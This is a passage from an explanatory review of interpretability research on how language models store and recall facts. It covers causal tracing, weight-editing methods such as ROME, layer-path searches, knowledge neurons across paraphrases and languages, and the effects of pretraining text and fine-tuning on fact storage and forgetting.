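| Random neurons, same number | 48.0% | 41.0% | 48.0% |
| All neurons | 69.2% | 59.9% | 35.7% |

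Training only the degenerate neurons taught the model nearly as many new facts as training the whole model, and made it forget far fewer old ones. But training random neurons also taught it almost half of the new facts, though only 13% in GPT-2. A model can therefore learn a new answer in neurons with no particular connection to the old one, so where it learns the new answer is weak evidence of where it stored the original. Researchers who edit whole layers have run into the same problem.

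### Causal tracing

Meng and colleagues introduced causal tracing in 2022 to find out which layers matter for recalling a fact, and Hase and colleagues later used it on GPT-J. With the prompt "The Eiffel Tower is located in", the researchers corrupt the embeddings of the subject's tokens (the vectors that enter the first layer) so that the model can no longer tell which building the prompt is about. They then restore one value saved from a normal run, such as the output of a single feed-forward layer at the subject's last token.

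Suppose "Paris" has a probability of 80% in the normal run and 10% in the corrupted one. If restoring one layer's output raises the probability to 45%, it has recovered half of the lost probability. Repeating this for every layer and token position shows where restoration helps most.

*Reproducibility Study of "AlphaEdit"* (2026) summarises the main result as a disproportionate dependence on a few feed-forward layers in the middle of the model. Meng and colleagues interpreted those layers as key-value memories that retrieve the fact from the subject's representation. Even if the fact is concentrated in a few layers, each layer contains thousands of neurons, and the fact could depend on any number of them.

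A large recovery also does not prove that the restored layer contains the fact. The corruption removes the subject's identity, and restoring a value may only bring that identity back. Later layers could then supply "Paris" as usual. The map may show where the model finishes identifying the building in the prompt, while the fact itself could be stored elsewhere.

### Why edits work away from the traced layer

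ROME, the editing method that Meng and colleagues introduced alongside causal tracing, is based on the assumption that the traced layer is a good place to change a fact. According to *EngramEdit* (2026), such methods first choose a layer and token position, usually with the help of causal tracing. They then calculate the layer output that would make the model predict the new answer, and change the layer's weights to produce that output.

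In a simplified form, the weight change is a short formula. Let W be the layer's second linear map, a the list of its neurons' coefficients when the model reads the subject, and t the output that leads to the new answer. The edited map is

W′ = W + (t − Wa) aᵀ / (a · a)

When the model processes the subject after the edit, the layer's output is W′a = Wa + (t − Wa) = t. The Wa terms cancel, so the output is t whatever W contained before. The edit would work just as well in a layer that had never contributed to the fact, provided that a suitable t exists and later layers pass its effect on to the final prediction.

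This helps explain why Hase and colleagues found that tracing results in GPT-J were almost no help in choosing which layer to edit. Tracing measures what a layer contributes to the old answer, and the edit overrides that contribution. They also tried an editing task closer to tracing, in which the edited model had to give the original answer even when the subject was corrupted. Tracing results then predicted editing success somewhat better, but the choice of layer was still a far better predictor.

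The same formula shows that the edit is itself distributed, because it changes the value vector of every neuron active on the subject, in proportion to the neuron's coefficient. The edit also affects other subjects, through the cross-talk that limits associative memories. If the edited subject has coefficients a and a second subject has coefficients b, the layer's output for the second subject shifts by (a · b)/(a · a) times the full correction.

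Later work has moved further from the idea that facts sit in a few middle layers. *Rethinking Sequential Locate-Then-Edit* (2026) cites several 2025 studies in which editing deeper feed-forward and attention layers worked better than editing early feed-forward layers, but still lists the distribution of facts across layers as an open question. It also describes many edits as superficial, meaning the model produces the new answer without absorbing the new fact. This is another reason not to infer a fact's location from a successful edit.

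### Tracing a path through the layers

Causal tracing tests how much one part of the model can restore. In *Factual Retrieval in LLMs Is a Redundant, Distributed and Non-Contiguous Process*, Hochman, Shapira and Goldberg (2026) instead looked for a minimal attribute-computation path, a set of layers that is enough to recall a fact but stops being enough if any layer is removed. They studied Llama 3.1 8B (2024, 32 layers) and Qwen3 8B (2025, 36 layers), counting each whole block, with its attention and feed-forward parts, as one layer.

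The main example is the prompt "The mother tongue of Angela Merkel is", which the model should complete with "German". The first operation, called lock, copies the vectors at the positions of "Angela Merkel" after a certain layer into every higher layer at those positions, so the higher layers can't process the name further. The model processes the rest of the prompt as usual and can still use the copied vectors when doing so. If it still answers "German", the name needed no more processing after that layer. In this example, the earliest such layer is layer 9.

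The next step is to find which of the layers up to 9 are needed to process the name. An operation called isolate sends the name's vectors through selected layers only. The first selected layer receives the original embedding of "Angela Merkel", and each later one receives the output of the selected layer before it. The skipped layers receive values from another prompt, "The mother tongue of Bill Gates is", for which the right answer is "English". Any other part of the prompt that relies on a skipped layer will get information about Gates.

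The search began by skipping as many layers as possible. When the embedding of "Angela Merkel" was sent directly to layer 5, the model answered "English", so something necessary had been skipped. When it was sent to layer 4, the model answered "German", so layer 4 became the first step of the path. The furthest possible jump from layer 4's output was to layer 8. The search continues until it reaches the layer found by locking, or until locking an earlier output is enough to produce the answer. Such jumps are possible because each layer adds its output to the residual stream, so a vector that has missed a few layers still has a form that later layers can use.

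Hochman and colleagues ran the search on 2,000 prompts per model from CounterFact, Meng and colleagues' dataset of factual prompts. They used only prompts that the model answered correctly with a single token. The path lengths count the initial embedding as one step.

| Average per path | Llama 3.1 8B, main path | Llama 3.1 8B, alternative | Qwen3 8B, main path | Qwen3 8B, alternative |
|---|---|---|---|---|
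| Path length | 5.91 | 9.47 | 7.97 | 10.47 |
| Last layer needed | 4.61 | 13.93 | 7.97 | 18.06 |
| Layers skipped | 0.7 | 6.46 | 2.0 | 10.4 |

On the main paths, the name typically had to pass through several layers, but processing finished fairly early. Excluding the embedding, the average Llama path used about five layers and skipped less than one. Only 33.1% of Llama's main paths skipped any layer, compared with 78.6% of Qwen's. The title's description of retrieval as non-contiguous therefore fits Qwen's main paths much better than Llama's.

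### Alternative and hybrid paths

The researchers then removed the requirement to finish by the layer found through locking and let the search use any layer in the model. They found a different path for 80.1% of the prompts in Llama and 82.7% in Qwen. These alternative paths were usually longer, ended much deeper in the model and skipped many more layers.

Two paths count as different if they differ in any layer, so an alternative path may share some layers with the main one. Full redundancy, as in case C, would require two paths with no layers in common. The averages suggest that the alternative paths mostly use deeper layers, but they don't show how often the two paths share no layers.

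Hochman and colleagues also joined the beginning of a main path to the end of the corresponding alternative. For example, if the main path used layers 2, 4 and 6 and the alternative used layers 5, 11 and 14, a hybrid might use layers 2, 11 and 14. At least one such hybrid worked for 35.4% of the prompts in Llama and 32.8% in Qwen. For these facts, the later layers could evidently work with output from the beginning of either path, which would be unlikely if each path were a self-contained copy of the fact.

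A path's final vector did not always carry all the information required for the right answer. When the researchers overwrote this vector and its later copies with values from the other prompt, the model no longer gave the right answer in over 99% of the main paths. But when they kept only this vector and replaced everything before it at the name's position, the model still failed in 44.5% of cases in Llama and 56.1% in Qwen. In those cases, the computation at other words in the prompt must have depended on information from earlier steps of the path.

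In about 15% of the paths, the correct information was needed at the positions of other words as early as layer 0. Hochman and colleagues did not expect this, because the model should not have worked out a specific fact about the person so early. Perhaps information about the name itself reaches those positions, and the model retrieves part of the answer there. If so, a path through the name's position would trace only part of the recall.

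### What the paths leave open

A model may need a layer to recall a fact even if that layer stores no part of it. Hochman and colleagues explain that the layer may retrieve information from the weights, prepare the vector so that a later layer can do so, or convert the result into a form that the model can read out. The model may need some early layers only to combine "Angela" and "Merkel" into one person. Hochman and colleagues conclude that the knowledge itself is distributed across several layers, but the experiments support the weaker claim that recalling it takes several layers of computation.

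The paths also don't show how many neurons are involved. Each layer of Llama 3.1 8B has 14,336 feed-forward neurons, so a path of five layers could depend on anywhere from five neurons to more than 70,000. A fact could depend on several layers but only a few neurons in each.

The search is greedy, meaning it always takes the longest jump available and never goes back. It might jump to layer 4 and then have to go through layers 5, 6, 7 and 8, when a shorter jump to layer 3 would have allowed a direct jump to 8. The search can miss both shorter paths and additional ones, so Hochman and colleagues regard their figures as a lower limit on redundancy.

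However, the intervention may exaggerate redundancy because it forces the model into states that don't occur when it reads a prompt normally. To check how much the Gates values mattered, the researchers repeated the search, replacing those values in the skipped layers with a copy of the latest vector on the path. The path lengths hardly changed, but the alternative paths ended later on average, at layer 17.73 instead of 13.93 in Llama and 20.87 instead of 18.06 in Qwen. The number of steps in the recall therefore seems fairly stable, while the depth of an alternative path depends partly on the search method.

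Hochman and colleagues also say they don't know whether the model uses the alternative paths in ordinary operation. The paths could be working backups, as in the self-repair seen in other ablation experiments, or leftovers from training that happen to work when someone routes information through them.

The researchers suggest that tracing and editing results differ because recalling a fact requires several steps, and an edit could succeed at any of them, whether or not the fact is stored there. This is plausible but probably incomplete. Hase and colleagues could edit GPT-J successfully at almost every layer, including many well after the middle. If GPT-J resembles the two newer models, a name needs no further processing in most of those later layers. An edit can still work there because it adds a strong new signal to the name's vector, which later tokens in the prompt use.

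### Single access points and several layers

These results can be consistent with the entity cells that Yona and colleagues found if, as they believe, the cells only give access to facts that later layers supply. In their experiments, one neuron was often enough to restore facts about a person who did not appear in the prompt, but only while the rest of the model was working. Hochman and colleagues tested which later layers the model can do without.

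The toy model shows this if we add an early neuron that activates the four neurons of case B. Switching off the early neuron removes all four contributions and the answer with them, so the fact looks concentrated. If we instead switch off any one of the four, the remaining total of 3 is still enough to produce the answer, so the fact looks distributed. Both results are correct, but they apply to different stages.

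The depths are consistent with this account. In Qwen2.5-7B, nearly all the candidate cells were in layers 0 to 5, and in Qwen3 8B, the main paths ended at layer 8 on average. The degenerate neurons in GPT-2 and Llama 2 were mostly in the middle and final layers. Because these are different models, the depths give at most a rough order of events.

Hochman and colleagues also looked for a point at which the model had identified the entity. They inserted vectors from each path into another prompt and checked whether the model could write out the entity's full name. It could do so at some point along only 12.9% of Llama's main paths and 9.1% of Qwen's. These figures are lower than one might expect if recall always began with a clear representation of the entity. They do not rule out entity cells, however, because a vector could activate the right facts without containing the name in a form that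 the model can spell out.

The alternative paths are harder to reconcile with a single access point. Suppressing the Obama cell in Qwen2.5-7B removed most of the model's recall about Obama, so no backup made up for the loss. Any alternative paths may have depended on the same cell, or the model may not use them in normal operation. Multiplying the cell's activation by −3 may also have sent a misleading signal to later layers and disrupted the backups.

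Both groups studied Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3 8B, but neither model had entity cells as clear as those in Qwen2.5-7B. The strongest evidence for single access points and the evidence for alternative paths therefore come from different models. A direct test would be to search for paths in Qwen2.5-7B and check whether every path for an entity includes the layer that contains its cell. If some paths skip that layer and still produce the right answer, the model can reach the fact without the cell.

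## How the wording of a question changes which neurons answer

"The capital of China is" and "China's capital is" are two prompts for the same fact. If the fact has its own neurons, both prompts should depend on them. But a model could also use a different set of neurons for each prompt, as in one version of case C. Earlier results fit both possibilities. Several names for Barack Obama led to the same entity cell in Qwen2.5-7B, but the degenerate neurons in GPT-2 and Llama 2 suggest that separate groups can support one fact. Dai and colleagues' knowledge neurons can't distinguish between the two possibilities, because their method discarded any neuron that appeared for too few wordings.

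### Overlap between paraphrases

To measure how often paraphrases share neurons, Chen, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *Knowledge Localization*, searched for knowledge neurons separately for each wording of 27,610 facts from ParaRel, which has about nine wordings per relation. They then gave each fact a consistency score:

consistency = (neurons found for at least two wordings) / (neurons found for at least one wording)

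Suppose one wording leads to six neurons and another to seven, with one neuron in both sets. Together the sets contain 12 different neurons, so the score is 1/12, or 0.08. If they shared two neurons, the score would be 2/11, or 0.18. The researchers called a fact inconsistent if it scored below 0.1, so only the first example would count, even though nine of the 11 neurons in the second also appear for just one wording.

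They repeated the search with three attribution methods. The last column of the table combines their published average scores for consistent and inconsistent facts.

| Model | Inconsistent facts, Dai and colleagues' method | Inconsistent by all three methods | Average score, all facts |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 (2019) | 44% | 42% | 0.13 |
| Llama 2 7B (2023) | 60% | 55% | 0.11 |
| Llama 3 8B (2024) | 84% | 77% | 0.05 |

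An average score of 0.05 means that about 95% of the neurons found for a typical fact in Llama 3 appeared for only one wording. That is especially low given that the score rises with the number of wordings. If each neuron had a 10% chance of appearing for any given wording, the expected score would be about 0.05 with two wordings but 0.37 with nine.

Small changes in wording sometimes changed which neurons were active. In one of the researchers' examples, replacing "has the position of" with "holds the position of" changed the active neurons only a little for Suleiman I, a shah, but a lot for Christoph Ahlhaus, a mayor.

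Some of the mismatch may come from the measurement. A neuron that falls just above the attribution threshold for one wording and just below it for another counts as a mismatch, even if its contribution has hardly changed. The three methods are all versions of integrated gradients, so their agreement doesn't rule out a shared weakness. The researchers also report a highly significant difference in score between consistent and inconsistent facts, but they had used that same score to sort the facts into the two groups, so the groups were bound to differ.

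### Erasing the neurons for one wording

If each wording has its own neurons, erasing the neurons for one wording should leave the model able to answer the others. Chen and colleagues tested this by setting the weights of those neurons to zero. They also erased all the neurons found for any wording of the fact. The table shows the results of both methods, and of a third described below, for inconsistent facts in Llama 3.

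| Neurons erased | Fails on original wording | Fails on other wordings | Unrelated answers unchanged | Rise in perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Found for the original wording | 34% | 4% | 90% | 5% |
| Found for any wording | 36% | 40% | 50% | 105% |
| Selected by consistency-aware score | 34% | 30% | 88% | 9% |

Erasing the neurons found for one wording had almost no effect on the other wordings. For consistent facts, though, the model failed on the other wordings 30% of the time, so the overlap score does predict how far an edit carries over. But the model usually still answered the original wording correctly, so the neurons found for a wording were often not essential even for that wording.

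Erasing the neurons for all nine wordings affected more paraphrases, but it also doubled the model's perplexity on ordinary text and changed half of its answers to unrelated questions. The nine sets overlap little, so together they contain many neurons, and the experiment did not test the effect of erasing the same number of random neurons. Some of the failures may therefore reflect general damage to the model.

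The third method looks for neurons that contribute steadily across wordings. Each neuron's score is

0.7 × (average over wordings) − 0.3 × (standard deviation over wordings)

The researchers edited the neurons that scored above 30% of the maximum. Suppose a fact has nine wordings. A neuron that contributes 1 to every wording scores 0.7. A neuron that contributes 9 to one wording and nothing to the rest also averages 1, but its standard deviation of 2.83 lowers its score to −0.15, so the method leaves it out.

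Erasing the steady neurons made Llama 3 fail on 30% of the other wordings and did much less damage than erasing everything. Chen and colleagues present this result as support for what they call query localisation, the view that neurons belong to a query rather than to a fact. But the result also counts against a strict version of that view, because even "inconsistent" facts seem to have some neurons in common across wordings. The separate searches may have missed these neurons because others scored higher on each prompt.

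The part shared across wordings may also be easier to find as a direction spread over many neurons. *The Knowledge Microscope* reports that erasing learned features removed facts more reliably across rephrased questions than erasing neurons did.

### Whether attention selects the neurons

In the second part of query localisation, Chen and colleagues propose that a model may hold several sets of neurons for a fact and that its attention layers select the set that suits the question. To test this, they found the token positions that received the most attention in each head (an attention layer has several heads, each with its own pattern of attention). They then lowered or raised the attention to those positions.

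Lowering the attention reduced the activation of the neurons found for that wording and made the right answer less probable. The activation of neurons found for other wordings, and of random neurons, changed little. Raising the attention had a smaller effect on the answer, which the researchers attribute to the model already selecting the right neurons.

These results show that the neurons' activity depends on attention, but they don't show that attention selects between alternative sets of neurons that store the fact. Weakening attention would disrupt any neurons that respond to information from the rest of the prompt, whether or not the model had another set available. A more direct test would be to transfer the attention pattern from one paraphrase to another and check whether the first paraphrase's neurons become active.

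### Neurons that keep their influence

Another way to study wording is to choose neurons using one prompt and measure the effect of the same neurons on other prompts. Yavuz (2026), in *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?*, did this with questions that require two facts, such as who killed the father of the main character of *The Lion King*. The right answer is Scar, and the intermediate answer is Simba. Yavuz selected 12 neurons and replaced their activations with those from a question that asked only for the main character. In most cases, the model then gave the intermediate answer.

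Yavuz tested 10 or 11 questions in each of three models from 2024 and 2025, with 1 to 1.7 billion parameters, and measured the effect of every possible subset of the 12 neurons. The subsets most effective on the original wording were also most effective on paraphrases, with rank correlations of 0.97 to 0.98. On other questions, the same 12 neurons removed only 9–18% of the right answer's lead. These groups were therefore fairly specific to a question and stable across its wordings.

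This is compatible with the low overlap in ParaRel, because a neuron can influence the answer to a paraphrase without being among the highest-scoring neurons for it. Yavuz's prompts also shared a question-and-answer format, which may have made the final position, where the interventions took place, more similar across wordings.

Stability across wordings doesn't prove that neurons hold a fact. In a separate test on Qwen3-0.6B, Yavuz found 12 neurons whose removal cut the model's lead for the right answer by 27% on questions about capitals. Their effects carried over to paraphrases almost perfectly, yet replacing their activations with those from questions about other capitals made almost no difference. The neurons provided a nearly constant signal that the model needed to answer any of these questions, so a high overlap score for them would not show where the model stores a particular capital.

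### Longer answers and school subjects

Most of this research uses facts with one-word answers, because attribution methods explain a single number. Chen, Dejl and Toni (2025), in *Identifying Query-Relevant Neurons in Large Language Models for Long-Form Texts*, handled longer answers by turning them into options in a multiple-choice question. The model had to output only the letter of the right option, and the researchers attributed that letter's probability to individual neurons. They used three prompt templates and shuffled the options. However, the neurons that help a model recognise a correct answer may differ from those that help it write one.

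They applied the method to Llama 2 7B, a 2023 model, using 552 questions from six school subjects and 600 factual questions in six languages. To remove general-purpose neurons, they multiplied each neuron's attribution score by

log(number of questions / (number of questions that select the neuron + 1))

With 100 questions and natural logarithms, the method multiplies a neuron's score by 3.0 if the neuron was selected for four questions and by 1.4 if it was selected for 24. The researchers also excluded neurons that appeared for more than 30% of questions. Many of these were in the top layer and promoted common words or option letters. About 13 neurons remained per subject question and 15 per language question, below the method's limit of 20.

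Doubling these neurons' activations changed the probability of the right answer 4.4 times as much for related questions as for unrelated ones in the subject tests, and 41.2 times as much in the language tests. With an adapted version of Dai and colleagues' method, the ratios were 1.0 and 6.7. Tests on Mistral-7B, another 2023 model, supported the same conclusions.

The researchers report that neurons for school subjects form visible regions in the middle layers of Llama 2, while neurons for languages are more scattered. Their maps plot each neuron by its layer and its number within that layer. This numbering is arbitrary, because renumbering the neurons in a feed-forward layer along with their weights would leave the model's output unchanged. The maps can therefore show that neurons cluster at certain depths, but two neighbouring neurons in a layer are no more closely related than two distant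 ones.

The regions also weren't exclusive. The overlap between the neurons for any two subjects was 0.35 to 0.49, compared with 0.02 to 0.13 for any two languages. The language figures compare all the neurons found for one language with all those found for another, so they don't show whether the same fact uses different neurons in English and French.

### The same fact in different languages

In their 2023 study of degenerate neurons, Chen and colleagues located each fact's neurons in English and Chinese and kept those that appeared in both languages, which they called language-independent knowledge neurons. In multilingual versions of BERT and GPT, most of these neurons were in the last one or two layers.

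To test them, the researchers divided the average change in probability for the targeted facts by the change for unrelated facts. They calculated this ratio once with the neurons suppressed and once with them boosted, then added the two results. Neurons that affected all facts equally would score 2.

| Neurons edited | BERT, English | GPT, English | BERT, Chinese | GPT, Chinese |
|---|---|---|---|---|
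| Shared by both languages | 2.36 | 2.54 | 7.18 | 8.87 |
| Found for the other language | 2.14 | 2.40 | 2.29 | 2.35 |
| Each language's neurons in turn | 3.80 | 4.29 | 4.09 | 3.65 |

The shared neurons had a clear advantage in Chinese. In English, they were barely more specific than neurons that affect every fact equally, and editing each language in turn worked better. Some of the shared neurons may be general-purpose neurons like those in the last layer of GPT-2.

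In a later test with more languages, *One Mind, Many Tongues*, Cao, Chen and colleagues (2024) tested four models, including Llama 3 8B, on 7,849 facts in seven languages, with several paraphrases of each fact. They scored neurons higher for contributing steadily across both wordings and languages. When they selected neurons using only one wording per fact, those neurons were 13–18% less effective at changing the answer, which is further evidence that a single prompt is an unreliable way to identify the neurons involved in a fact.

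Erasing the shared neurons in Llama 3 scored 68% for removing the targeted facts across languages, compared with 41% for erasing the same number of random neurons. But only about 10% of unrelated answers stayed the same. Cao and colleagues explain that an edit has to change many neurons to work in several languages. Because so many unrelated answers changed, the edit's success on the targeted facts is weak evidence that the erased neurons are specific to those facts.

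There is better evidence that languages share mechanisms for processing a relation. *On Relation-Specific Neurons in Large Language Models* (2025) identified 3,000 neurons per relation using only English prompts. Switching off a relation's neurons in a model with 7 billion parameters also lowered accuracy on that relation in nearly all of the five other languages tested. *How Do Multilingual Language Models Remember Facts?* (2024) found that models represent the subject and relation in largely the same way across languages, but that how they extract the answer depends on the language. A model could therefore use some of the same steps to recall a fact in different languages, but different neurons to produce "Germany" and "Allemagne".

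### Different answers to the same question

Models sometimes answer a question differently when it is reworded. Besides testing neurons, Yavuz asked each model 20 two-step questions in two wordings. Qwen3-1.7B got 12 right in the first wording and 14 in the second. Gemma-3-1B got 11 right in each, but only nine questions right in both. Rewording changed whether the answer was right for two questions in Qwen and four in Gemma. The models and the question set are small, so these rates are only a rough guide.

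Larger models also fail to recall facts consistently. In Calderon and colleagues' 2026 study, GPT-5 and Gemini 3 failed to recall 25–33% of facts. A model failed on a fact if it missed any one of four questions, which included reworded and reversed versions, so its failure rate on a single question would be lower. If failures were independent, a rate of 7–10% per question would be enough to produce the 25–33%.

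A reversed question differs from a paraphrase because it asks the model to retrieve a different item. The associative memory described earlier shows why this can be hard. Its matrix W turns the input vector e₁ into the answer vector u₁. Multiplying W by u₁ instead gives

W u₁ = (e₁ · u₁) u₁ + (e₂ · u₁) u₂ + … + (e_N · u₁) u_N

This is a sum of answer vectors and doesn't recover e₁. Storing "the capital of France is Paris" in such a memory therefore doesn't automatically store the answer to "Paris is the capital of which country?" A real model may learn both directions from its training text, but it could store them in different neurons. The ParaRel experiments can't show whether the neurons differ, because all the paraphrases of a fact have the same object as their answer.

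### Whether inconsistent neurons predict inconsistent answers

One might expect a model to answer less consistently when paraphrases activate different neurons, but nobody appears to have tested this fact by fact. Chen and colleagues measured overlap between neurons and the effects of editing them, but did not compare a fact's overlap score with how often the unedited model changed its answer.

Their results suggest that using different neurons for different wordings does not necessarily make a model less reliable on paraphrases. After they erased the neurons for one wording of an inconsistent fact, Llama 3 still answered the other wordings correctly 96% of the time, so it could reach the same answer without those neurons. Llama 3 also had far more inconsistent facts than GPT-2, but it is a much stronger model and is unlikely to be less reliable on paraphrases.

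Any correlation could also have a common cause. Chen and colleagues speculate that facts a model has learned well may be the ones with consistent neurons. Yavuz's experiments suggest that confidence could play a similar role. When the right answer had only a small lead, two non-overlapping groups of neurons could each change the answer in 13 of 15 cases, compared with 4 of 13 when the lead was larger. A small lead would also make an answer easier to change by rewording the question. The result is exploratory because Yavuz chose the cutoff between small and larger leads after seeing some of the data.

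A useful test would therefore compare facts that have similar numbers of paraphrases and for which the model favors the right answer by similar margins. It would check whether facts whose paraphrases share fewer neurons still produce more inconsistent answers. Including reversed questions would show whether the two directions of a fact share neurons, and whether they share more in models that can answer in both directions.

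## How pretraining data and ordinary fine-tuning change storage

The neurons that matter for a fact can change with the wording of the question, perhaps partly because of the text the model learned the fact from. This is hard to study in ordinary models because facts that appear on the web in many wordings also tend to appear often. Researchers have therefore trained small models on text about invented people, so that they control every appearance of each fact.

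### One biography or five

In an earlier part of *Physics of Language Models*, from 2023, Allen-Zhu and Li invented 100,000 people, each with a birth date, birth city, university, subject, employer and city of work. They wrote a biography of each person with one sentence per attribute, using about 50 templates for each attribute. They trained a GPT-2-style decoder with 124 million parameters on the biographies alone, then fine-tuned it on questions and answers about half of the people. They then tested it on questions about the other half, whose facts had appeared only in the biographies.

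The model could reproduce the biographies almost perfectly in every version of the experiment, but its ability to answer questions varied enormously.

| Biographies of each person in training | Questions answered correctly |
|---|---|
| One, with the sentences in a standard order | 9.7% |
| One, with the sentences shuffled | 4.4% |
| Five wordings, standard order | 41% |
| One wording, shuffled five times | 70% |
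| Five wordings, each shuffled | 96.6% |

Even the 9.7% came mostly from birth dates, which always directly followed the name. A model more than five times as large, trained on each biography 1,350 times, also failed.

The order of the sentences helps to explain this. In the standard order, the employer comes fifth, after the birth date, birth city, university and subject. There are 67,200 possible birth dates and 200 cities, so those two attributes identify nearly everyone. A model can therefore predict the employer by learning that the person born on a certain day in Princeton works at Meta, without linking the employer to the name. A question that gives only the name then lacks the cue the model learned to use. If the order varies between biographies of the same person, the employer sometimes comes first, and the model has to predict it from the name alone.

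### Where the attributes become readable

Allen-Zhu and Li checked this explanation with linear probes. They took a model trained on the biographies but not on any questions, and froze it except for a small adjustment to its input embeddings. They then trained a linear classifier to predict each attribute from the final layer's vector at various points in the text. With one biography per person, the classifier's accuracy on employers was only about 2% until the word just before the employer's name, where it rose to nearly 100%. With five reworded and shuffled biographies per person, the classifier was almost always right from the first point tested, before the text had given any attribute.

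Shuffling mattered more than rewording for the employer attribute. At the first point tested, the probe identified the employer 97% of the time when the model had trained on one wording in five orders, but 5.5% of the time when it had trained on five wordings in the standard order.

Another test probed the model when its input was only a person's name. The probe's accuracy closely tracked how well the model answered questions after fine-tuning. The probe cannot have supplied the facts itself, because the same kind of probe failed on models trained on a single version of each biography.

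This is the cleanest evidence that the form of the training text changes how a model stores facts, and not only how it answers. The two models had the same architecture and learned about the same people and attributes. They also had the same amount of training, about 540 readings per person, either of one biography or of five read about 108 times each. The difference was already present before the models learned to answer questions. In terms of the associative memory described earlier, both models stored the answer vector for "Meta", but with different input vectors. Changing the input vector changes the matrix, so the models differ in their weights as well as in how the fact is accessed.

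Allen-Zhu and Li describe the less accessible facts as distributed, meaning spread over the words of the biography. Varied text made each attribute readable at one place, the name. The probes do not measure how many neurons a fact depends on, so this change could involve either more neurons or fewer.

### Limits of the wording effect

A model can store a person's biography well after seeing only one version of it, if other people's biographies vary. Allen-Zhu and Li added another 100,000 people, called "celebrities", with five reworded and shuffled biographies each. Accuracy on the original people, who still had a single shuffled biography, rose from 4.4% to 86.8%. Adding text from Wikipedia and books instead did not have this effect. The model seems to have learned to link attributes to names from the celebrity biographies and applied this to everyone.

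Mixing questions into the training text from the beginning also worked, even with one biography per person. The model correctly answered 86.6% of questions about people whose questions it had never seen. *Understanding Fact Recall in Language Models* (2025) argues from experiments on 10,000 invented people that mixed training teaches knowledge, while training in two stages encourages memorisation.

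In *Rote Learning Considered Useful*, Wu, Das and colleagues (2025) had eight language models memorise pairs of subjects and objects joined by a meaningless token, then fine-tuned the models on a small set of meaningful prompts. The models could then use the memorised facts in response to such prompts, although they had learned each fact by repetition. This fits the explanation above, in which the cue is what matters and variety is one way of getting the model to use the right one. The subject was the only useful cue in the memorised text, so the models had to link the object to it even without variety.

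Paraphrasing may also help less than the biographies suggest. In *Knowledge Acquisition During Pre-training?*, Lee, Huang and colleagues (2026) found that, with the number of training tokens fixed, replacing some paraphrases with conceptual reformulations improved learning, even when they tested recall with sentences almost identical to the original document. Paraphrases helped only with smaller batches, when the model processed fewer examples per update.

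In their last experiment, which matters for retrievers built on BERT, Allen-Zhu and Li gave their decoder BERT's two-way attention and trained it to fill in blanked-out words. The model answered questions about birth dates and fields of study well but did poorly on most other attributes, however varied the biographies were. When "Bellevue" is blank and "WA" is visible next to it, the state is an easier cue than the person's name, so training does little to link the city to the name. The month, day and year of a birth date do not predict one another, so the name is the best cue.

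### How facts form during training

Zucchet, Bornschein and colleagues (2025), in *How do language models learn facts?*, used similar biographies to track a model as it learned. Their main model was a decoder with 8 layers and 44 million parameters, trained on biographies of 64,000 people. For each person, they held out five of the 25 templates for each attribute so they could test the model on sentences about that person it had never read.

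Learning went through three phases. The model quickly learned general statistics, such as how common each birthplace is. Its performance then plateaued at the best level possible using these statistics but no information about individuals. It began to connect people with their attributes only after this plateau, whose length was almost proportional to the number of people.

During the plateau in performance, the model's attention layers changed so that it increasingly attended to the person's name before predicting a birthplace. To test whether this change mattered, Zucchet and colleagues took the attention patterns of a partly trained model and imposed them on a new one throughout its training. When the patterns came from after the plateau, the new model had no plateau. Patterns from very early in training slowed the new model's learning, probably because at that stage a model attends to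 words that indicate the type of attribute rather than to the name.

They argue that training can store a fact in the right place only once this attention pathway exists. When the model predicts the wrong city, training sends a correction back through the network. If attention at the city's position draws mainly on the name, the correction reaches the feed-forward layers that process the name. Otherwise, much of it goes to irrelevant words. This may also explain why celebrities help, since a model could form the pathway from people who appear often in its training data and then use it for everyone. The plateau became shorter when Zucchet and colleagues made some people appear more often than others.

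### What new facts do to old ones

Zucchet and colleagues then fine-tuned the model only on new people. Within a few hundred steps, its performance on the original people collapsed, while it had learned very little about the new ones. The collapse was worse with more new people. Mixing in biographies of the original people helped the model recover later but did not prevent the initial drop.

The attention patterns hardly changed during this collapse, so the researchers suspected the feed-forward layers. They trained a single feed-forward layer with 256 neurons and no attention to memorise 8,192 pairs of random vectors and labels. When they then trained it on new pairs, it suddenly lost the old ones too. Interference within feed-forward layers is therefore the most likely explanation, though the researchers did not trace it to particular neurons in the language model.

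The old facts may still be stored after the collapse. *When Forgetting is not Catastrophic* (2026) analyses a simple model in which every fact's key includes a direction common to all facts. Fine-tuning on new facts then shifts all the old ones by the same amount, plus an amount specific to each. For example, suppose any two input vectors have a dot product of 0.5 because of their common direction, and the right answer to each old question leads all others by 1. Storing three new facts with the answer "Cairo" raises the score of "Cairo" by 3 × 0.5 = 1.5 for every old question. The model now answers "Cairo" to all of them, but subtracting a single vector from its outputs would restore every old answer.

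Some observations fit this account. Zucchet and colleagues found that the model could still answer some questions about the original people after its average performance had fallen to about that of a model with no knowledge of specific individuals. In related experiments, performance on questions about people learned earlier sometimes improved again without further training on them. *Understanding New-Knowledge-Induced Factual Hallucinations in LLMs* (2025) cites a study in which newly learned answers became more probable even in irrelevant contexts, as we would expect from a shared shift.

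Larger models show a milder version of the problem. *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?* (2024) varied the share of fine-tuning questions whose answers the model did not already know. The model learned those answers much more slowly than ones consistent with its knowledge, and as it learned them, its tendency to answer other questions wrongly rose linearly. *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It* (2026) recreates this experiment and interprets the wrong answers as forgetting. It measures forgetting on facts that the model knew well before fine-tuning and did not see during it.

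Fine-tuning on facts that were already in a model's training data can improve its recall of them. Zucchet and colleagues trained a model on 8,000 frequent people and 120,000 rarer ones, and it learned roughly half of the rarer people's attributes. Further training on the rarer group raised this to nearly 70%, without the sudden collapse that training on new people caused.

Changes in a model's weights are a poor guide to changes in its factual knowledge. *Analyzing the Effects of Supervised Fine-Tuning on Model Knowledge* (Ye, Yang and colleagues, 2025) reports that models fine-tuned on 1,920 examples could do up to 14% worse than models fine-tuned on 240, and that up to 90% of the parameter updates in fine-tuning added nothing to a model's factual knowledge. Undoing such updates sometimes improved the model's answers. This is a reason for caution about Chen and colleagues' finding that new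 facts altered most degenerate neurons, since many of those alterations may not have affected recall.

### Whether instruction tuning moves facts

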